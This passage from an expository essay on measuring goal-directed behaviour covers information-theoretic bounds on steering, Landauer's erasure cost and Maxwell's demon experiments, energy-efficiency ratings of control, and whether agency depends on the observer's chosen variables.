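Wentworth suggested that observing one bit might at most roughly double the amount of optimisation, since someone who can't see the bit can still guess it and be right half the time. The 21-bit example fits this, with 21 bits of optimisation when the bit is observed and 10 when it isn't. But as he pointed out, doubling can't explain his hidden-bit example, in which observation raises the amount from zero to one. In that example wrong guesses cancel right ones, so guessing achieves nothing. The same is true of guessing shifts on the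 level ring.

### From low entropy to a stated goal

Under the theorem, any predictable outcome counts as steering, even one that misses the target. A limit on how well a system can reach a particular goal would be more useful for judging goal-directedness.

Replacing entropy with expected utility, which seems the obvious choice, makes the theorem useless. Suppose ending at position 3 has a utility of 1 and ending anywhere else has a utility of 0. If the blind policy may choose its distribution of starting states, it can have the cart always start at 5 and always shift it by 6. That raises the utility from 0 to 1, and no sighted policy could gain more. The blind term therefore covers every possible improvement, so the observer can't infer from an improvement that the steering needed any information.

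A post on an online forum in 2026 offers a version that works with KL divergence. The goal is a distribution g over outcomes, and a policy's loss is the divergence of g from the outcomes it actually produces, averaged over the starting states:

L = Σ p(x) D(g ‖ p(outcome | x)).

The loss is zero if the policy produces the goal distribution from every starting state. Writing L_blind for the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve with the actual distribution of starting states, the result is

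L_blind − L ≤ I(X;C) + a correction.

The correction is zero when the loss is zero, so a policy that meets the goal perfectly must have at least L_blind bits of information. To see why, suppose a blind policy replaces the original and takes each action as often overall as the original did, as in the shuffling test. The average divergence of the original actions from the shuffled ones is exactly the mutual information, I(X;C). The outcomes can't diverge by more than the actions that led to them, because ignoring a variable never increases a divergence. Since the original outcomes match the goal, the shuffled policy's loss is at most I(X;C), and so is L_blind.

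The post's first example is a person who has to run an errand when there is a 50% chance of rain. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and the goal is to go out with an umbrella only if it rains. The best blind policy is to choose at random whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so someone who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem doesn't show that any information is needed here, because staying at home always leads to the same outcome, failure, and so removes the full bit of entropy without any knowledge of the weather. Staying at home plays the same part as the winch on the level ring.

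The example also shows that the inequality would be false without the correction. Someone who makes the right choice about the umbrella 99 per cent of the time, whatever the weather, has a loss of 0.01 bits, which is 0.99 bits less than the coin's. But their choices need to share only 0.92 bits of information with the weather.

In the other main example, a service can fail in six ways and an operator has five possible repairs, with at least one that works for each fault. The original theorem gives a much lower minimum for the information that a perfect operator needs. To see why, suppose there are four equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and the outcome is whether the service works. A perfect operator removes 2 bits of entropy. A blind operator who always tries the first repair could remove 1.58 bits if only the other three faults ever occurred, because the service would then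 always stay broken. The original theorem therefore gives a minimum of only 0.42 bits. With the new version, the best blind policy is to pick a repair at random, which has a loss of 2 bits, the same amount of information that the perfect operator actually uses.

The new baseline is also easier to calculate, since it uses the actual starting states instead of searching through every possible distribution. The post gives a procedure that starts with all actions equally likely and adjusts their probabilities step by step towards the best blind policy. It works if, for every starting state, some action can produce each outcome that the goal allows.

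One reason for caution is that the author had substantial help with the proofs from two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the result on a forum rather than in a journal. The perfect case is easy to check by hand, but the general correction takes a much longer argument. Another is that the loss penalises guaranteed failure unusually heavily. A person who always takes the umbrella is suitably equipped half the time, as is a person who tosses a coin, but the first person's loss is infinite because they never succeed on dry days. An observer who cares only about the overall success rate would rate the two equally.

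### Having information and using it

All these results give a minimum for the information a system must have, but a system can have much more than it uses. In the guessing game, a player could read all five bits and then enter the opposite of each. The guess would contain all the information in the secret, but the final entropy would stay at 5 bits, and the player would do slightly worse than one guessing blindly because the guess would never be right.

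The controller with the backwards motor makes a less contrived mistake. It still has 3 bits of information about the cart's position, but the carts end up spread evenly over the four odd positions, so the entropy falls by only 1 bit. On a ring of nine positions, the same mistake would remove no entropy, because each starting position would lead to a different final position.

Trusting a poor sensor too much also wastes information. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures a system's distance from a target along a straight line and moves the system back by the measured amount. Suppose the system's position and the sensor's error both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the position. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the original error with an equally large sensor error, so the entropy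 stays the same. If it corrects by half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most that the theorem allows.

Mutual information can also arise without a sensor. Suppose a launcher places the cart on the level ring according to a timetable, and the controller takes its shifts from a matching timetable. The shift and starting position then share 3 bits, and the cart always ends at position 3. If an experimenter placed the cart by hand, the controller would fail in most runs. To show that a system detects its starting state, an experimenter therefore has to set that state independently.

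Mutual information isn't a model of the world either. It relates the action to the starting state, but choosing a good action also depends on what the actions do. With the backwards motor, the controller has the same information about the cart but chooses the wrong shifts. *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about knowledge of the dynamics among its open questions.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives part of the answer by measuring how much a policy reveals about its environment. The paper considers an environment with n states and m actions, and assumes that every possible set of rules for how the states change is equally likely. Seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then gives exactly n log m bits of information about the rules. For eight states and eight actions, that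 is 24 bits. A plain table of instructions could hold that much, since 24 bits is just enough to list one action for each state. The result doesn't require anything inside the system to predict what will happen.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *General agents need world models*, that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Generalising to such goals is a much more demanding condition than any in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. The controller on the level ring has one target and reaches it in one move, so their result gives no reason to think it has a model.

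### Steering as spending what learning gains

*Steering as Dual to Learning* proposes that learning builds up mutual information between a system and the world, and that steering uses it up. In the level ring, the controller's memory shares no information with the cart's position before the controller reads the sensor, and 3 bits afterwards. Once the cart has moved to position 3, the memory still records where it started, but this no longer helps predict where the cart is, because it ends at 3 wherever it started. Steering has used up the 3 shared bits and reduced the entropy of the cart's position by 3 bits.

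The accounts balance in this way whenever each action is one-to-one:

ΔH = I(X;C) − I(X′;C).

The entropy removed equals the information the controller shares with the starting state minus the information it still shares with the final state. With the backwards motor, the final position still depends on the shift, and the two share 2 bits. The controller therefore gained 3 bits of information about the starting position but used only 1 to reduce entropy.

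Another claim in the proposal is that a system must learn in order to steer, though it can learn without steering. One objection is that some steering needs no learning, since a blind action can lower the entropy of one part of the world while raising it elsewhere. The theorem supports this objection, because a blind policy can remove up to B bits of entropy without any information, so learning is needed only to remove more than that. After the run, the controller's memory still holds old starting positions, and clearing it for the next run releases heat.

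## What ordered outcomes cost in energy

On the level ring, the controller's record of where the cart started can't vanish, because the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale. If the controller erases its memory for the next run, the record must go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules, and moving it there releases heat.

### Maxwell's demon and its memory

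Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, quotes an 1867 letter in which James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that guards a hole between a hot gas and a cold one. The being lets slow molecules leave the hot side and fast molecules leave the cold side. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder without any work, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. A simpler version of this demon opens the hole only for molecules coming from the right, so the gas gradually collects on the left. Samengo treats this gas as goal-directed because it ends up in the left chamber whatever arrangement its molecules started in.

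A light one-way flap cannot replace the demon, because heat makes the flap jiggle open at random and let molecules back through. Richard Feynman showed that a similar device, a ratchet, can do work if it is colder than the molecules that push it, but it is then an ordinary heat engine running on a temperature difference.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle, observes which half holds the molecule, and lets the molecule push the partition to the empty end. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Integrating that pressure from half the box to the whole box gives the work the molecule does, kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from heat in the surroundings, and the demon can repeat the cycle, so each bit of information seems to provide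 a little free work.

Charles Bennett showed that the demon can store its readings without using energy if its memory starts blank and has enough room. A demon with a million blank bits could run Szilard's engine a million times and obtain 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Its memory would then be full of random readings, which it would have to erase to continue.

### The price of a blank memory

In 1961, Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2 in physical units. Resetting it to 0 reduces this entropy to zero, and the second law requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so the reset must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Samengo gives the minimum as kT per bit, but the standard figure of kT ln 2 is about 31 per cent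 lower.

Erasing a bit therefore takes at least as much energy as Szilard's engine gains from it, so the demon gains no net energy. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) credits Bennett and, independently, Oliver Penrose with noticing that this removes the threat to the second law.

On the level ring, the memory is equally likely to hold any of eight shifts, so resetting it means erasing 3 bits. At 300 kelvin this releases at least 3 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹, or 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per run. The controller could avoid releasing this heat by reversing the reading, but only while the cart is at its starting position. Once the cart has moved to 3, its position is the same whatever the shift was, so nothing outside the memory shows which shift to cancel.

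The same problem arises in computers, because many logical operations lose information. The operation AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. Two random inputs have 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so the output leaves out 1.19 bits. Samengo describes how Edward Fredkin dealt with this by adding variables that start in a known state and end up holding the missing information. He called their final values garbage, since they aren't part of the answer. The controller's old shifts are garbage in the same sense. A machine can avoid erasing its garbage as long as it has blank variables left to fill.

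Some physicists dispute that erasure is the step that costs energy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy cost to measurement instead. Landauer's figure of kT ln 2 also has an exception. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment in which the bit is a bead in a trap with two wells of different sizes, and resetting it can take less than kT ln 2 of work on average.

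A simple calculation suggests that the choice of memory can shift the required work between resetting and writing. Suppose the well for 0 has four times as much room as the well for 1. In half the resets, the bead expands into four times the space, which can provide kT ln 4 of work. That averages kT ln 2 per reset, enough to offset the work needed for erasure. But writing the next reading means squeezing the bead into the small well half the time, which takes kT ln 2 of work on average. The total for writing and resetting is therefore the same as with equal wells, and this total is all that someone judging a system that runs repeatedly needs.

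### Friction on the tilted ring

The tilted ring has no memory to reset, but its cart also goes from eight possible positions to one, so the surroundings must again gain at least 3 bits of entropy. Friction produces this entropy by heating the track. A cart that starts higher leaves more heat, and carts from positions 1 and 7, which are equally high, leave their heat in different places. The heat soon spreads, and nobody could recover the starting position from it. If the cart weighs 100 grams and descends a millimetre, friction releases about a thousandth of a joule, roughly 10¹⁷ times the minimum.

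A slope that reliably produces one outcome cannot release close to the minimum heat. For example, suppose a microscopic bead moves among eight positions on a ring, and position 0 is lower in energy than the other seven by an amount E. Heat keeps knocking the bead out of position 0, so E has to be about 6.5 kT for the bead to be there 99 per cent of the time. A bead that starts at a random position then releases 5.7 kT of heat on average as it settles, while the fall in its entropy requires only 2.0 kT.

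The heat released therefore doesn't show whether a system steers or settles, but the energy comes from different places. The controller needs power to reset its memory, whereas the cart on the slope uses energy it gained when somebody lifted it to its starting position.

### A supply of order and an outlet for waste

Samengo concludes that a system can reach its goal repeatedly only if it takes in something ordered and gets rid of something disordered. Animal cells take in glucose and oxygen, and give out carbon dioxide, water and heat. In DNA replication, the enzymes that add a nucleotide to the new strand end up in shapes that depend on where the nucleotide came from. They must return to their working shape before adding another, so they have to pass this information on. She says goal-directed behaviour requires metabolism in this broad sense, even in nonliving things.

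The argument is convincing for any system that keeps lowering entropy with a limited memory. The order it takes in can be blank memory instead of fuel. A cart that is certain to be at position 3 could serve as blank memory, because another controller could record a 3-bit reading by moving it. The level ring's controller has in effect traded its blank memory for an ordered cart. Samengo makes a similar point about evolution, in which the uniform products of one process become the ordered supplies of a more complex one.

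But her conclusion doesn't cover all goal-directed behaviour. If the cart starts every run at 5, a controller that always shifts it by 6 has nothing to record and no entropy to remove, so her argument sets no minimum on the energy it uses. Metabolism in her sense is also common among things without obvious goals. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while taking in wax and oxygen and giving out carbon dioxide, water and heat.

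### Measuring the heat from one erased bit

According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the first laboratory test of Landauer's bound on a general model of a one-bit memory used a single bead. The results appeared in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) give a fuller account in *Information and thermodynamics*. They held a glass bead, 2 micrometres across, in water with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second. The laser acted on the bead as two wells about a micrometre apart, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1.

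Each erasure had four stages:

1. The laser was strong at first, and the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high. The bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds on average to cross it by chance.
2. Over one second, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, so that a chance crossing took about 10 seconds.
3. They moved the whole container past the laser, faster and faster, so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well.
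4. They stopped the container and raised the barrier again.

The experimenters knew where the bead started, but they did the same thing for either starting position. Erasure is therefore a blind policy, like the winch that drags the cart to position 0 from anywhere.

They repeated each version a few hundred times, half starting from each well, and calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's movement. For each duration, they looked for the weakest force that moved the bead to the left well in at least 95 per cent of runs. The average heat fell as the drag stage got longer, and they fitted it with the formula ln 2 + 8.15/τ, in units of kT, where τ is the length of that stage in seconds. When they also fitted the constant, they got 0.72 instead of ln 2, which is about 0.69. The uncertainty in each measurement was about 0.15 kT.

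Some individual runs released less than kT ln 2, and some even absorbed heat, because the bead happened to drift the right way by itself. This doesn't violate the bound, which applies only to the average. The bound is also lower for erasure that sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)].

In one set of runs with a 40-second drag stage and too weak a force, only about 80 per cent succeeded. The average heat was 0.26 kT, above the minimum of 0.19 kT for that success rate.

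Bérut and colleagues didn't measure the heat released by lowering and raising the barrier, which is the weakest part of their experiment. They argued that this heat should average zero, and checked this with simulations of everything except the drag. They report the result as 0.7 kT and describe it as only 10 per cent of the bound. These figures can't both be right, since 0.7 kT is about the whole bound. The description would fit 0.07 kT, which is small enough not to affect the conclusion. Two independent experiments later confirmed their results.

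### Turning information into work

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) ran the process in the other direction in *Information heat engine*. They attached a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface at one point so that the pair could rotate. An electric field created something like a spiral staircase, and heat made the pair jump between steps, more often down than up.

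Every 44 milliseconds, a computer checked the pair's angle with a camera. If the angle was within a chosen range, which happened in 5.9 per cent of checks, the computer switched the field so that the steps moved and the pair was likely to drop onto the next step up. Otherwise it did nothing. The pair climbed the staircase when the delay between the check and the switch was 1.1 milliseconds, but went down when the delay was long, because the pair had moved by the time the computer switched the field.

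The experiment tests a version of the second law for systems with feedback:

gain in free energy − work done ≤ kT × I.

Free energy is the energy that a system can supply as work at a fixed temperature, and I is the information from the measurement, in nats (one bit is ln 2 nats). Each measurement provided 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. In each cycle, the pair's free energy rose by 0.062 kT more than the work done on it, which is 28 per cent of the maximum the information allowed.

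The same law explains where work is needed on the level ring. Bringing the cart from a random position to position 3 raises its free energy by 3 kT ln 2. The controller has 3 bits of information, so in principle it needs to do no work on the cart, and all of the minimum work goes into resetting its memory. With the backwards motor, the entropy of the cart's position falls by only 1 bit, but a controller that simply clears its memory still needs enough energy to erase 3 bits.

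### Why speed costs extra

The 8.15/τ in the bead experiment is the extra heat released by moving the bead at a finite speed. Water resists a moving bead with a force proportional to its speed, so covering the same distance in half the time doubles both the force and the heat from friction. With a drag stage of 5 seconds, the fitted formula gives 2.3 kT per bit. Resetting the level ring's memory with three such beads would release 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than three times the minimum.

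Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how much of this cost better control could avoid. If an experimenter can reshape the trap in any way at any moment, the least work W needed to erase a bit completely in time τ satisfies

ln 2 + v/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2v/(Dτ),

where v is the variance of the bead's starting position and D measures how quickly it diffuses. The two limits differ because of how far the bead has to go. In a slow erasure it ends up spread over the correct well in the usual way. In a very fast one it is cheapest to push the bead just over the dividing line, which is half the distance on average. Half the distance in the same time means half the speed, so the extra cost is a quarter as large.

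By this calculation, the 2012 experiment used 5.7 times as much extra energy as the best procedure would have needed. Proesmans and colleagues point out that no laboratory could follow the best procedure exactly, since it requires sudden jumps in the trap's shape. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) notes that a term inversely proportional to duration also appears in the limits for quantum systems and for erasure that sometimes fails.

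A controller has to measure as well as act, and reducing the energy wasted in one can increase the waste in the other. Kamijima, Funo and Sagawa (2024) show in *Finite-time thermodynamic bounds and tradeoff relations for information processing* that the schedule that wastes the least energy in the controller's memory is generally different from the one that wastes the least in the system it controls. In one of their examples, the controller, a Maxwell's demon, stops working when the total waste is minimised. It works again only with a schedule that wastes less in the controlled system but more overall.

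### Comparing entropy, optimisation power and work

On the level ring, the controller lowers the entropy by 3 bits, scores 3 bits of optimisation power, and needs at least 3 kT ln 2 of energy. The entropy reduction and the optimisation power are equal whenever the starting states and the baseline are both uniform over the same N states, the target set contains k states that rank equally and above all others, and the outcomes are spread evenly over that set. The entropy then falls from log₂ N to log₂ k, and every outcome scores −log₂ (k/N), so both quantities equal log₂ (N/k). If the N states also have the same energy, the minimum work required is kT ln 2 times this number.

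The agreement disappears when any of the conditions fails:

| Case | Optimisation power in bits | Fall in entropy in bits | Least work at 300 K, in 10⁻²¹ joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ring, always ends at 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Level ring, ends evenly at 2, 3 or 4, which rank equally | 1.42 | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| Level ring, always ends at 3, but 2, 3 and 4 rank equally | 1.42 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Level ring, always starts at 0, goal is to be anywhere else | 3 | −2.81 | −8.1 |
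| Tilted ring, slope included in the baseline | 0 | 3 | None |

In the third case the controller is more precise than its goal requires. It pays for the extra precision but scores nothing for it.

In the fourth case, the preferred outcome is disordered. Suppose that without a controller the cart stays at 0 in seven runs out of eight, and in the eighth a jolt sends it to one of the other positions at random. A controller that always sends it to a random other position scores 3 bits, although the entropy rises. The least work is negative because someone could extract work from a cart in a known position, as Szilard's demon does. Stirring milk into coffee also increases disorder while achieving an outcome that would be unlikely within ten seconds without a spoon.

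On the tilted ring the baseline already favours the outcome, so the score is zero although the entropy falls by 3 bits.

The general formula for the least work uses KL divergence. Suppose a system starts in thermal equilibrium with the distribution Q, and somebody wants it to have the distribution P, with the energies of its states the same at the end as at the start. The work needed is at least

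kT ln 2 × D(P‖Q),

with the divergence in bits. Proesmans and colleagues give this as the part of the cost that remains however slowly the process runs. The minimum heat for imperfect erasure is the same formula applied to a single bit, with Q giving each value a probability of one half.

Garrabrant's measure of optimisation uses the opposite direction, with the baseline first and the achieved distribution second. In the earlier example, where the probability of the good outcome rises from 50 to 90 per cent, this gives 0.74 bits. If the even split is the equilibrium, the least work corresponds to 0.53 bits, or 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The difference is greatest for a controller that never fails. Its score is infinite, but a slow enough process can put a cart at position 3 every time with 3 kT ln 2 of work.

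Optimisation power can set a minimum on the work if its baseline is the equilibrium in which the system starts. When every run scores at least s bits, all the outcomes lie in a set whose baseline probability is at most 2⁻ˢ. The divergence from the baseline is then at least s bits, so the work is at least s × kT ln 2. The average score does not set a minimum in this way, because a cart that nobody moves averages 0.95 bits and needs no work.

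Most baselines don't resemble an equilibrium. The tidying robot's 11 bits would correspond to 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but this figure doesn't measure the energy needed to tidy a room. The 11 bits came from the builder's belief that an untidy room would stay untidy, not from the random motion of its contents.

### Control per joule

If steering costs energy, it seems natural to rate systems by how much control they get for it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose such a rating in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, alongside another for learning. They measure control by empowerment, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce between the actions A and what the system's sensors later show, O. The rating is the highest achievable value of

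I(A;O) / expected energy used,

in bits per joule. On the level ring, eight shifts lead from a known start to eight different positions, so the empowerment is 3 bits. The tilted ring has no actions to choose from, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore separates the two rings. The fall in entropy and the heat released don't, and optimisation power does so only if the baseline includes the slope.

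But it separates them by what a controller could do, not by what it actually does. The controller with the backwards motor can still send the cart to eight different positions, so it has the same 3 bits, and so does one that chooses its shifts by rolling a die. Takahashi and Hayashi intend this, since they describe empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings, which a particular controller may use well or badly. A car without a driver, for example, has plenty of empowerment even though it isn't trying to get anywhere.

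Deciding which energy to count in the denominator is harder. Suppose the level ring's controller draws 10 watts constantly, each run lasts 10 seconds, and moving the cart takes an extra joule whatever the distance. If the controller uses all eight shifts equally often, it achieves 0.03 bits per joule of total energy, but 3.4 bits per joule of extra energy. Takahashi and Hayashi accept either method if the report states which one it uses, and recommend total energy as the default.

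Counting only the extra energy also gives a high score to a controller that hardly ever acts. If it moves the cart one place in one run out of a thousand and otherwise leaves it alone, its actions carry 0.011 bits per run, but the ratio rises to 11 bits per joule. On a ring without noise, making the moves even rarer raises the ratio without limit. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that ratios become unreliable when some actions use almost no energy. They prefer to report the empowerment available within a stated energy budget, which avoids this problem.

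A supply of blank memory creates another loophole. A machine can copy any number of bits into blank memory by reversible steps, releasing arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough. If nobody counts the energy used to prepare that memory, the number of bits per joule has no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require the energy total to include preparing the memory. With that rule, and for a machine that is used repeatedly, they suggest a yardstick of about 1/(kT ln 2), or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin. They call this only a plausible scale for control, and real machines fall so far short of it that it is no help in choosing between them.

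The paper's only worked example is about learning and compares two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger one compresses a text of a billion tokens (words or parts of words) by an extra 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, and its training took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more. Dividing the extra bits by the extra joules gives 0.1 bits per joule, but a text twice as long would have given 0.2 for the same two models. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number depends on conventions such as the length of the text. They give no measured figure for control.

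A narrower rating divides the heat a demon extracts by the minimum energy needed to erase its measurements, which Landauer's principle sets. This ratio can't exceed 1. *Artificially intelligent Maxwell's demon for optimal control of open quantum systems* (Erdman, Czupryniak and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rate a learning program that controls when to measure and cool a simulated quantum system. The scale is clear, but it leaves out the energy needed to run the program. The 28 per cent efficiency of the rotating beads likewise leaves out the energy used by the computer and camera. If these drew 100 watts, they used more than 10²² times as much energy per cycle as the beads gained.

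Ratings per joule are most useful for comparing two controllers that do the same job on the same equipment. Between different jobs, they mostly reflect the weight of the load, since a crane that puts a container in one of eight places uses far more energy than a motor that does the same with a toy cart. They are also poor evidence of a goal. A thermostat with an inefficient heater uses more energy than one with an efficient heater, but it is just as directed at keeping the room warm.

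## Checking how the verdict depends on the description

Every figure so far for the level ring depends on the choice to treat the cart as the system and to record it at one of eight positions. The sixth step of the assessment changes that description and repeats the judgement with the same cart, controller and runs.

### Redoing the level ring

The simplest change is to move the system's boundary. Suppose the observer treats the cart and the controller's memory as a single system, and the memory is blank when each run begins. This system starts in one of eight equally likely states, because the cart may be at any position. It also ends in one of eight equally likely states, because the cart is at position 3 but the memory holds one of eight shifts. The entropy is therefore 3 bits both before and after the run.

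Suppose someone changes the variables by adding ten binary registers to the apparatus. Each starts with a random 0 or 1, and a mechanism always resets them all to 0. The starting states now have 13 bits of entropy and the final state has none.

A less detailed record has the opposite effect. If the observer records only whether the cart's position is odd or even, the starting entropy is 1 bit. The cart always ends at an odd position, so the entropy also falls by 1 bit.

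| What the observer records | Entropy at start, in bits | Entropy at end, in bits | Fall, in bits | Optimisation power of ending at 3, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's position | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cart's position and controller's memory | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Controller's memory only | 0 | 3 | −3 | Cannot be stated |
| Cart's position and ten registers | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

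The last column varies much less than the fall in entropy because it uses the same target throughout, the cart at position 3, and the same baseline, a cart that nobody moves. Adding the memory or the registers doesn't change how often an unmoved cart is at 3. The score changes only when the record is too coarse to express the target, so that "odd" has to stand in for "at 3". If an observer names the target before changing the description, the verdict therefore depends much less on that change.

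The information requirement also holds when the description includes the registers. A blind policy can reset them, so the blind term in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem rises from 0 to 10 bits, and the controller still needs at least 13 − 10 = 3 bits of information about the starting state.

Leaving out detail can make a failure look like a success. If a record shows only whether each position is odd or even, the controller with the backwards motor, whose carts may end at any odd position, looks as reliable as the working one. Goal-directed behaviour can also disappear when detail is added. Samengo points out that if someone specified the state of every particle in the universe, its entropy would be zero and stay zero, so the complete description would contain no goal-directed behaviour.

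For continuous quantities, the measured change in entropy also depends on which variable the observer records. Suppose a process halves the radius of every droplet in a spray. The range of radii halves, so their entropy falls by 1 bit. But each droplet's volume shrinks to an eighth, so an observer who records volumes finds a fall of 3 bits. KL divergence from a baseline distribution gives the same answer for radii and volumes, but then the observer has to choose the baseline.

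### The dummy-variable objection

One reader of Flint's essay generalised the ten-register example into an objection. An observer can add any number of dummy variables that the process sets to zero. The basin of attraction then grows without limit while the target set stays the same size, so any system can look like an extremely powerful optimiser. Ten registers give the level ring 8,192 starting states, and a hundred would give it about 10³¹.

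The objection is weaker if the registers are imaginary. The assessment begins by starting the system from different states, and an imaginary register can't be set to different values. Real registers also have physical effects. For example, resetting ten random bits at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat.

Real but irrelevant variables are harder to exclude. A self-driving car might reset its trip meter on every journey to the stadium. If the meter has 10,000 possible readings, including it adds up to 13 bits to the fall in entropy, although the meter has nothing to do with finding the stadium. One remedy is to disable the reset, run the comparison again, and leave the meter out if the car still reaches the stadium from every starting point. The observer must first decide that arrival is the outcome of interest, because someone interested in the trip meter would keep it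 and leave out the stadium.

The reader who raised the objection suggested choosing the simplest adequate set of variables. But people can disagree about what is simple, and the reader doubted that any rule could guarantee that two observers would agree to within a fixed amount.

### The case that goals depend on the observer

Samengo compares observers to tailors, who make agents by deciding where to cut. A plant seems to build itself from soil and air because people count what grows every spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt left on the ground every autumn. A species seems to improve because its definition leaves out the corpses of those that failed. On her account, an observer searches the possible subsystems for one whose entropy falls, and then calls it an agent. She would be surprised by a world without such subsystems, because disorder would have to increase evenly everywhere.

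A group of agent foundations researchers reached a related view in 2022 while trying to connect Flint's definition with expected utility. A system follows a single path in any one run, so the other starting states in its basin are only possibilities, and some of the group hold that possibility and probability always depend on somebody's state of knowledge. The size of the target raises the same problem, because there is no standard way to measure an arbitrary set of states. If "small" means improbable, the target is small only for somebody who doesn't know about the controller. The group therefore treats the whole space of states, including the target set, as part of an observer's model. They use this to address the problem of dummy variables, since an observer has no reason to model registers that don't affect what they think possible.

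Their argument is strongest for processes that happen only once, such as the history of life on Earth. It is weaker for the level ring, where an experimenter can start the cart at each of the eight positions, so the other starting states actually occur in other runs.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. They start from an account on which an agent is a distinct individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Each condition, they argue, requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply, and the four commitments together make up a reference frame:

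- **A boundary.** Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.
- **A set of causal variables.** One method for finding agents in a causal model can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **A principle for recognising real goals.** Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
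- **A standard for adaptation.** A fixed rule that links inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

The level ring's controller is adaptive by the first of these two standards but not by the second.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems stronger than their argument supports. Their examples show that a verdict requires such a choice and that in many cases two plausible choices lead to different verdicts. It doesn't follow that all choices are equally good, or that plausible frames give different verdicts on every system. They acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

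### Entropy and the choice of variables

Physicists have had a similar dispute about entropy. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, calls entropy an anthropomorphic concept. On this view, a crystal has no definite entropy until someone specifies which variables define its state, and different experiments on the same crystal may use different variables.

He later gave an example that shows what depends on the choice. Suppose there are two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. A chemist who lets half a mole of each mix sees nothing happen and records no change in entropy. Then someone discovers a solvent that dissolves only one kind. A chemist with this solvent could have used the mixing to do up to about 1,700 joules of work at 300 kelvin, and so records an entropy increase of one bit per atom.

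The two chemists give different entropies for the same event, but each figure is correct for the work that chemist can get with the variables he or she can control. Similarly, someone who knows only that the cart is at an odd position can extract at most kT ln 2 of work from that knowledge, while someone who knows it is at position 3 can extract up to three times as much. On Jaynes's view, entropy therefore depends on the choice of variables, but experiments can still test how much work is available.

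### The case for a fact about the world

Critics object to measures of optimisation that depend on the observer. They argue that if entropy were just somebody's uncertainty, ice cubes would melt because people became less sure about them, which can't be right. They want a definition of optimisation that, like the definition of an atom, doesn't depend on how surprising the thing would be to an observer.

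*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends the Boltzmann entropy, which meets part of this demand. The Boltzmann entropy belongs to an individual system in its actual state and depends on how many detailed states look the same on a large scale, whereas the Gibbs entropy is defined for a probability distribution. The two are nearly equal for a large system in equilibrium. In other cases they can differ, and the paper argues that the Boltzmann entropy is then the one that corresponds to thermodynamic entropy.

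The model metal bar from earlier has 100 atoms and 50 units of energy. If all the energy is in the left half, there is only one way to arrange it, so the Boltzmann entropy is 0 bits. If each half has 25 units, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ arrangements, or 93.7 bits. The entropy rises as the bar evens out, regardless of what anyone knows about the bar.

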